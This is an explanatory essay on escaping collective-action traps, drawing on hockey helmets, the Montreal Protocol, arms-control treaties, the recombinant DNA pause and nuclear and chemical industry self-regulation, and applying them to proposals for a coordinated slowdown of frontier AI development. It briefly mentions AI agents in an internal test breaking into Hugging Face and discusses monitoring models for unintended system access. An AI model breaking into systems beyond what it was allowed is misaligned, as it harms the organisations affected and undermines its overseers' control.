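In 1969, after Ted Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury, a fellow hockey player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". The economist Thomas Schelling used the remark in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) to introduce a general theory of choices that depend on what others choose. Players also cited vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. Another player said he would now wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he was seen on television without one.

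The usual account of hockey helmets is that players would wear them only if a rule required it. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times claims that players always skated without helmets when free to choose, yet almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots. That could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

Suppose a helmet gives a player protection worth 10, but he loses 4 in comfort and vision. He loses another 12 to ridicule if he is the only one wearing a helmet, and this loss falls steadily to zero as the others put theirs on. Wearing a helmet leaves him 6 worse off when nobody else wears one, 6 better off when everyone does, and no better or worse off when half the league does. This is an assurance game. If the 12 were instead a loss of speed that didn't depend on what the other players wore, he would play without a helmet in any league that let him.

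The National Hockey League's later rule changes were close to a test of whether helmet use was a prisoner's dilemma. From June 1979 the league required helmets for new players, while those who had already signed a professional contract could opt out. It then made helmets optional for everyone in the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons. Barry (2019) recounts that one player tried going without for about ten games before putting his back on, and that by 1993–94 only one player in the league played without a helmet. In a prisoner's dilemma, players should have taken their helmets off once they were optional.

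Habit may explain part of this, since most players had by then worn helmets for years. But Barry also reports that only about 30 percent of players played without one in the season before the rule. The league had probably passed its tipping point, and the rule mostly finished a change already under way.

A rule can still help in an assurance game. Schelling points out that someone who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing one that his league requires. Schelling also asks how small a group can be and still gain from restraint while everyone else carries on. On the lake, the group needs at least 301 farms. In other cases, the number outside the group matters more. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back, however many of them there are.

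### A treaty that made it costly to stay out

CFCs, gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop using them altogether.

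The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals would take effect only when at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so nobody had to make cuts alone. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members. If staying out saves a country $100 million a year but costs it $5 million in lost trade for each member, it is $75 million better off outside when five countries have joined, but better off inside once more than 20 have. The trade penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the minimum number of ratifications helps countries reach the tipping point together.

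The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them convert their factories. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and use of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 percent.

The CFC trap was easier to escape than most because the United States, the largest user, had reason to act whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, its main CFC producer, could also sell the replacements.

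Some producers cheated anyway. After 2012, emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 began to rise, although no country admitted making it. Air samples revealed the increase, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after scientists published the evidence. Schelling notes that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices or only their total. In this case, measuring the total revealed the cheating, and wind patterns helped show where it was happening.

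### Limits that enemies could check

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed two weeks later.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to end nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. So the treaty left out underground tests, and the Americans and Soviets carried on with them for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued. France and China didn't sign, and they kept testing in the air,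 France until 1974 and China until 1980.

By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let inspectors in. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

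Inspection works best against large-scale cheating. Suppose missiles are hidden in separate places and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding each one. They will probably miss a single missile, but they have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one of 50. A single missile hardly matters between countries that have thousands of warheads, so both sides could accept the risk of missing one.

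Finding a violation doesn't stop it, though. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The only real penalty for a violation was that the other side could rearm. That deters a country only while it prefers mutual restraint to an arms race.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no routine inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because such weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear missiles. Since countries seemed to give up little by renouncing these weapons, it seemed enough for them to promise to do so.

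The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it was hidden behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

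Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he visited their former weapons sites and found them disused. If his colleagues shared his assumption, inspections might have removed one of their reasons to cheat. But a plant that makes vaccines can also grow weapons, so inspections would have been difficult. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk.

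### Scientists who agreed to wait

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause before February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

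The 1974 voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research covered only some experiments and, for most of those, lasted about seven months. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and a scientist who broke the moratorium couldn't publish the results without revealing the violation. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made safety rules a condition of its grants.

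Researchers found restraint harder when they had more to gain. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the government had not yet certified. The group said it destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. Most of the experiments soon appeared safer than scientists had feared, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. So Asilomar shows that researchers can pause briefly, but not whether they would keep waiting if the danger turned out to be real.

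### Two industries with a shared reputation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The backlash also hurt operators that hadn't caused the accident. According to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), 100 planned plants were lost to it. The official investigators concluded that obeying government rules wasn't enough and that the industry also had to enforce its own standards (Pate, *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*). One industry leader admitted to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, that companies had confused safety with compliance.

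By the end of the year the utilities had founded INPO, which sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. Membership is voluntary in theory, but according to Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The utilities' main motive was probably fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant. Devanney thinks they acted because American law made them insure one another against accidents, but in 1979 an accident elsewhere could cost an owner at most $5 million for each of its reactors.

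INPO can also call on the government. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* mentions that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

American reactors have become safer since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because government enforcement also became stricter, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that strong federal regulation would still be necessary.

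In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had expelled no one for failing to comply.

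King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, polluted more than non-members to begin with and didn't improve any faster.

Companies may have joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, which would make the comparison unfair to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no benefit. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised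 toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress.

Lenox (2004) lists the usual causes of such failures in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Bad performers join to hide among good ones, members neglect their promises after joining, and outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. INPO's inspections and its link to insurance made all three harder.

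INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a plant that shared its methods or shut down for repairs lost no customers to a rival. Newer companies may see membership differently. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are balking at joining.

### Why some cases worked

| | Actors | Could others see cheating? | Penalty | Cost of restraint | Did a disaster come first? | Result |
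|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alanya's rota** | About 100 fishermen | At once | Neighbours' anger | Low | No, only fights | Worked |
| **Hockey helmets** | Hundreds of players | At once | League discipline | Low | Serious injuries | Worked |
| **Montreal Protocol** | 24 countries, later all | Mostly, from air samples | Lost trade | Low, with substitutes | The ozone hole | Worked |
| **INF Treaty** | Two superpowers | Mostly, with inspectors | The rival rearms | Moderate | No | Lasted about 30 years |
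| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Most countries | Rarely | Almost none | Seemed low | No | The Soviet Union broke it |
| **Recombinant DNA pause** | A small research field | On publication | Lost reputation, later grants | Low and brief | No | Held |
| **INPO** | All US nuclear utilities | Yes, with inspectors | Lost insurance, a shutdown | Moderate | Three Mile Island | Mostly worked |
| **Responsible Care** | 130 to 160 companies | Hardly | None in practice | Varied | Bhopal | No measurable benefit |

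The number of actors mattered less than one might expect. Nearly 200 countries gave up CFCs, while a ban on biological weapons failed because of one country. A disaster wasn't always enough, since Bhopal led only to Responsible Care, a voluntary industry program. The two clearest failures had weak monitoring and weak penalties. But restraint involved little sacrifice in most of the successes, so we can't infer much from them about how well the same methods would work when the sacrifice is large.

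The list also makes escape look easier than it is, because people write more about traps that somebody escaped. If groups escape 20 of 100 traps, and historians record 90 percent of the escapes but 30 percent of the failures, the record will contain 18 escapes and 24 failures. The success rate will then look like 43 percent instead of 20. Ostrom's team reduced this bias by including groups that had failed, and comparing INPO with Responsible Care helps for the same reason. But those two industries differed in many ways besides their inspections, and eight cases are too few to separate the causes. The record also can't include a trap that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to describe it.

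### Which conditions hold for AI

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, far fewer than the fishermen of Alanya. They need data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph these data centres, so a large one is at least as hard to hide as a missile factory. The developers also share a reputation to some extent. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island alarmed every utility.

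But a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing. The same machines can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, just as one plant can produce vaccines or weapons. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, and outsiders may not hear of them. If the power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes a 100-megawatt site to train today would need about 3 megawatts in five years. A limit on large training runs might therefore start out as easy to check as the INF Treaty and become as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention.

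A single violation could also matter much more with AI. Inspectors could miss one missile without serious consequences, but one secret training run might give its owner a decisive lead, so a 10 percent chance of finding it would be too low.

Higher stakes also make it harder to set penalties that work. In the trade example, 21 members were enough to make a country give up $100 million a year. If that country expected advanced AI to be worth $10 billion a year, the same penalty from each member would work only with more than 2,000 members, and there are only about 200 countries. With 200 members, each would have to inflict ten times as much damage, and some of that damage would fall on its own exporters.

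DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but a developer that stops making its models more capable has only partial substitutes. It can keep selling its existing models, make them more reliable, or build narrow systems for jobs such as designing drugs. These options would reduce the cost of restraint for a company that mainly wants revenue, but they would do little for a company or government that wants to be ahead of everyone else.

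Within one country, AI companies could resemble the nuclear utilities if outsiders inspected them and the law punished violations. Unlike the utilities, they would still be competing for the same customers, so they would need stronger penalties than INPO needed. Without inspections and penalties, Responsible Care is the better guide to how they would behave. Between the United States and China, no regulator or insurer has authority over both. Arms control is the closest precedent, and its most durable limits covered things each side could check for itself.

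## How AI developers and states might slow down together

The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the missiles covered by the INF Treaty only because the other did too, and each could send inspectors to check. AI developers who wanted to slow down together would need similar mutual commitments and a way to verify them. They would also have to make the penalties for cheating outweigh the gains, and keep developers outside the agreement from gaining so much that members abandoned it.

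### When a developer would agree

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make a company more willing to be careful when its rivals might not be. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

- **High trust.** The company thinks its rivals will probably be careful too.
- **Shared upside.** It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
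- **Low exposure.** It loses little if it is careful and a rival rushes.
- **Low advantage.** It gains little by rushing while a rival is careful.
- **Shared downside.** It does badly if everyone rushes.

The company's payoff is *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it rushes, and *d* if both rush. If it estimates that the rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

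In the two-developer race where each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 47, −8.4, 53.8 and 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone can't help, because a company gains by rushing even if it trusts the other to be cautious. A fine for rushing lowers both *c* and *d*, the payoffs for a company that rushes.

| Expected fine for rushing | How sure a company must be that its rival is careful |
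|---|---|
| 0 | No degree of certainty is enough |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 30 | It is careful whatever the rival does |

An expected fine above 6.8 turns the race into an assurance game, in which a company does best by slowing down if it trusts the others to do the same. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a fine of 40 is worth 20 if inspectors catch half of all cheats and only 10 if they catch a quarter. That drop in detection would raise the level of trust a company needs before slowing down from 39 to 85 percent.

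An agreement can also reduce a careful company's exposure by letting it speed up again as soon as it catches a rival rushing. If this raised *b* from −8.4 to 5, a company facing an expected fine of 10 would need to be only 61 percent sure that its rival would also be careful, instead of 85 percent.

Trust and distrust can both reinforce themselves, since a company that sees its rivals trusting it less has reason to trust them less in return. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers open up to inspection gradually, so that none of them risks much at any one step. They also recommend joint safety research, and note that companies can agree on a level of safety while still competing on everything else. They cite an early promise by OpenAI, which said in 2018 that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and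 help it. But OpenAI would have decided which project qualified and when, so a rival could hardly have relied on the promise.

### Proposals and promises by December 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, though the letter is often read as a call for one.

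The letter binds no company, but in an assurance game it could help by showing each developer that people at rival companies share its worries. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing, writing that the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

In September, Amodei proposed a plan that began with embedded evaluators, who could also check whether companies kept to an agreed pace. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

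*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how companies might limit the pace under this plan. They could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Companies could also limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

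Amodei turned some of these ideas into five principles for legislation on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Developers at or near the frontier would have to:

1. assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and publish serious incidents
2. accept tests and audits by the government or by outsiders it has approved
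3. give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's
4. wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation
5. meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability

The waiting period sets the clearest limit on speed. If a generation takes four months to build, a 90-day wait would stretch that to at most seven months. The wait matters more as AI research gets faster. If developers could build a generation in a week, a 90-day wait would still limit them to fewer than four a year. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 17 a year at that speed.

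A developer could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. It could also make many improvements that are each too small to count as a new generation. To prevent that, regulators would need a good measure of capability.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It would limit how far AI can surpass people, and raise the limit as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

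OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model has a perplexity of 8, its predictions of the next word are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress.

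Perplexity gives a single number, but developers could compare their numbers only if they tested their models on the same secret text. Perplexity can also miss progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity results as a first step. It complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is the lack of trust that Askell and her co-authors describe.

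The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these arrangements that several rivals have signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to computer systems. At each company, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check that this monitoring works.

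On 3 December, the companies and the White House set a timetable, CNA reports. By the end of the year, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

These controls could prevent accidents, but a company could pass every audit and still train new models as fast as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Each company's auditors also report to its own board, so rivals may learn little that would persuade them to be more careful.

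| | Who it binds | What someone checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Pacing the Frontier*, July** | Nobody | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| **Amodei's coordination plan, September** | Nobody yet; later, companies and states that agree | Safety standards and the rate of progress | Depends on the agreement or law |
| **White House Accord, September** | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal safety controls | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty |
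| **Amodei's five principles, November** | Nobody yet; later, all developers near the frontier | Risks, safeguards and waiting periods | Authorities could stop training, internal use or release |
| **OpenAI's proposal, November** | Nobody yet; later, developers that accept the standards | Capability and safeguards | No penalty named |

As of December 2026, no instrument on this list requires anyone to slow down, and the only one that specifies a serious penalty is an outline for a law that nobody has passed.

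### Could a joint slowdown break antitrust law?

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive, and judge others by weighing their benefits against their harms.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would then probably fail. A plan to fund safety research jointly, with each company still setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend. The law may therefore permit the kind of cooperation that slows development least.

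In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

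Several current and former officials agree that existing law allows companies to work together on safety. They can point to a 2014 policy statement in which the government said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because Lehane was talking about current safety discussions while Amodei also wants limits on progress.

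AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance that autumn. Companies can already ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance, but a favourable answer wouldn't protect them from private lawsuits.

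Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill by September. As described, the exemption would help companies warn one another but would not cover an agreement to slow down.

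A law can avoid the problem of companies agreeing with one another to slow down. Congress could, for example, require every developer to wait 90 days. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. For that reason, Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to set the pace in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

### Would joint rules protect the leaders?

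*The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's plan would strangle new companies with rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), from the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, makes a similar case. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators itself, then asks governments to impose them on its competitors, which could raise those competitors' costs. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for everyone.

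Anthropic's request for regulation reveals little about its motives. A company might ask for a rule that binds its rivals because it wants to weaken them, or because it wants to be careful and couldn't do so alone without falling behind. A better test is which companies the rule would burden most. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $500 million. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable new models would instead burden the leader most, because others could catch up while it waited.

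Lawmakers could exempt small developers from expensive paperwork but apply safety limits to any developer whose model passed a certain level of capability. A newcomer could then catch up with the leaders without being free to overtake them recklessly. But catching up would shrink the leaders' advantage, giving them more reason to rush as soon as the rules allow it.

Someone independent would have to set the levels. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps write a safety threshold gains some influence over when its competitors can release models. The same concern applies to OpenAI's preference for perplexity, if that measure suits the way OpenAI builds AI.

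Weak penalties are a more serious problem than entrenchment for the voluntary schemes. Signatories that break the White House's AI accord risk little more than their reputations until its commitments become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

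Suppose a company could earn an extra $5 billion from a new model by breaking a rule, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching it. If the company could keep the money even when caught, a fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. If the authorities could block the model instead, the company would earn nothing extra when caught, but it would still be tempted to cheat unless it also lost another $5 billion, for example through a long ban on training its next model.

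A company barred from releasing a model could still use it to speed up its own research, so Amodei's principles would let the authorities stop training and internal use too. Stopping internal use would also matter for safety, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

### Would China catch up?

Even a strict American law would bind only developers the United States can reach. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and work at half speed for a year, making only six months of progress. The table measures progress in months of work at the speed before the slowdown.

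| Chinese progress during that year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| 12 months' worth | 1 month |
| 9 months' worth | 4 months |
| 6 months' worth | 7 months |

The top row assumes that Chinese companies wouldn't slow down. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that they probably would, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow.

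The lower estimate rests mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from public release. The analysis suggests adding about two months to the American lead, because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

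The higher estimate begins with computing power. According to IFP, an American think tank, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals. Judging by how AI has improved with more computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead, 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Adding those 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13 to 14 months.

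Chinese companies can also follow by reading about methods that American companies have shown to work, stealing secrets, or waiting a few months to buy the same training material for much less. The analysis therefore suggests that following is probably worth more than 6.5 months.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of a lead computing power gives. If a 16-fold advantage put American companies only 10 months ahead, an actual gap of seven months would mean that Chinese companies had gained only three by following. The lead from computing power could be that small if Chinese companies use their computers more efficiently. According to the analysis, this is doubtful, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should discover more shortcuts, but there is little direct evidence on the value of distillation.

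If the estimate is roughly right, a limit on computing power would shorten the United States' lead less than one might expect. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power and Chinese companies gave up none, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead it supports would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese companies still made up half of that lead by following, the actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about five.

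American companies could instead keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models. Chinese companies would then have older models to learn from, so the American lead would probably hold or even grow, according to the analysis. The delay would give American companies more time to test a model before the public uses it, but it wouldn't make it easier to control a model they already use internally for research.

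American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data others can extract by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences worked, American companies would start a slowdown with a bigger lead. But Chinese companies would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

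Chinese companies' ability to follow the leaders matters particularly for AI agents that write software, where they appear to have copied most and are closest to the frontier. One campaign by Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Skill at writing software also helps an AI attack computers or build its successor, so the average gap of seven months may overstate the American lead in some of the most dangerous abilities.

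### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US government has not embraced a slowdown. In October, Trump created a federal Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) also describes his reluctance to restrain the industry.

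After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. China confirmed the talks, calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither limits AI development, but an incident channel can still help two states that are racing. If one state's AI agents attacked the other by accident, the first state could explain this before the other retaliated.

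A treaty would also need to offer China something for slowing down. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement while keeping its export controls on China. Controls on chips limit what a country outside the agreement can gain while others hold back, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. But a country could escape the Montreal ban by joining the treaty. Export controls that stayed in place whatever China did would slow it down without giving it a reason to agree to anything. If the United States relaxed them in return for Chinese restraint, China would get the chips it needed to speed up if the agreement collapsed.
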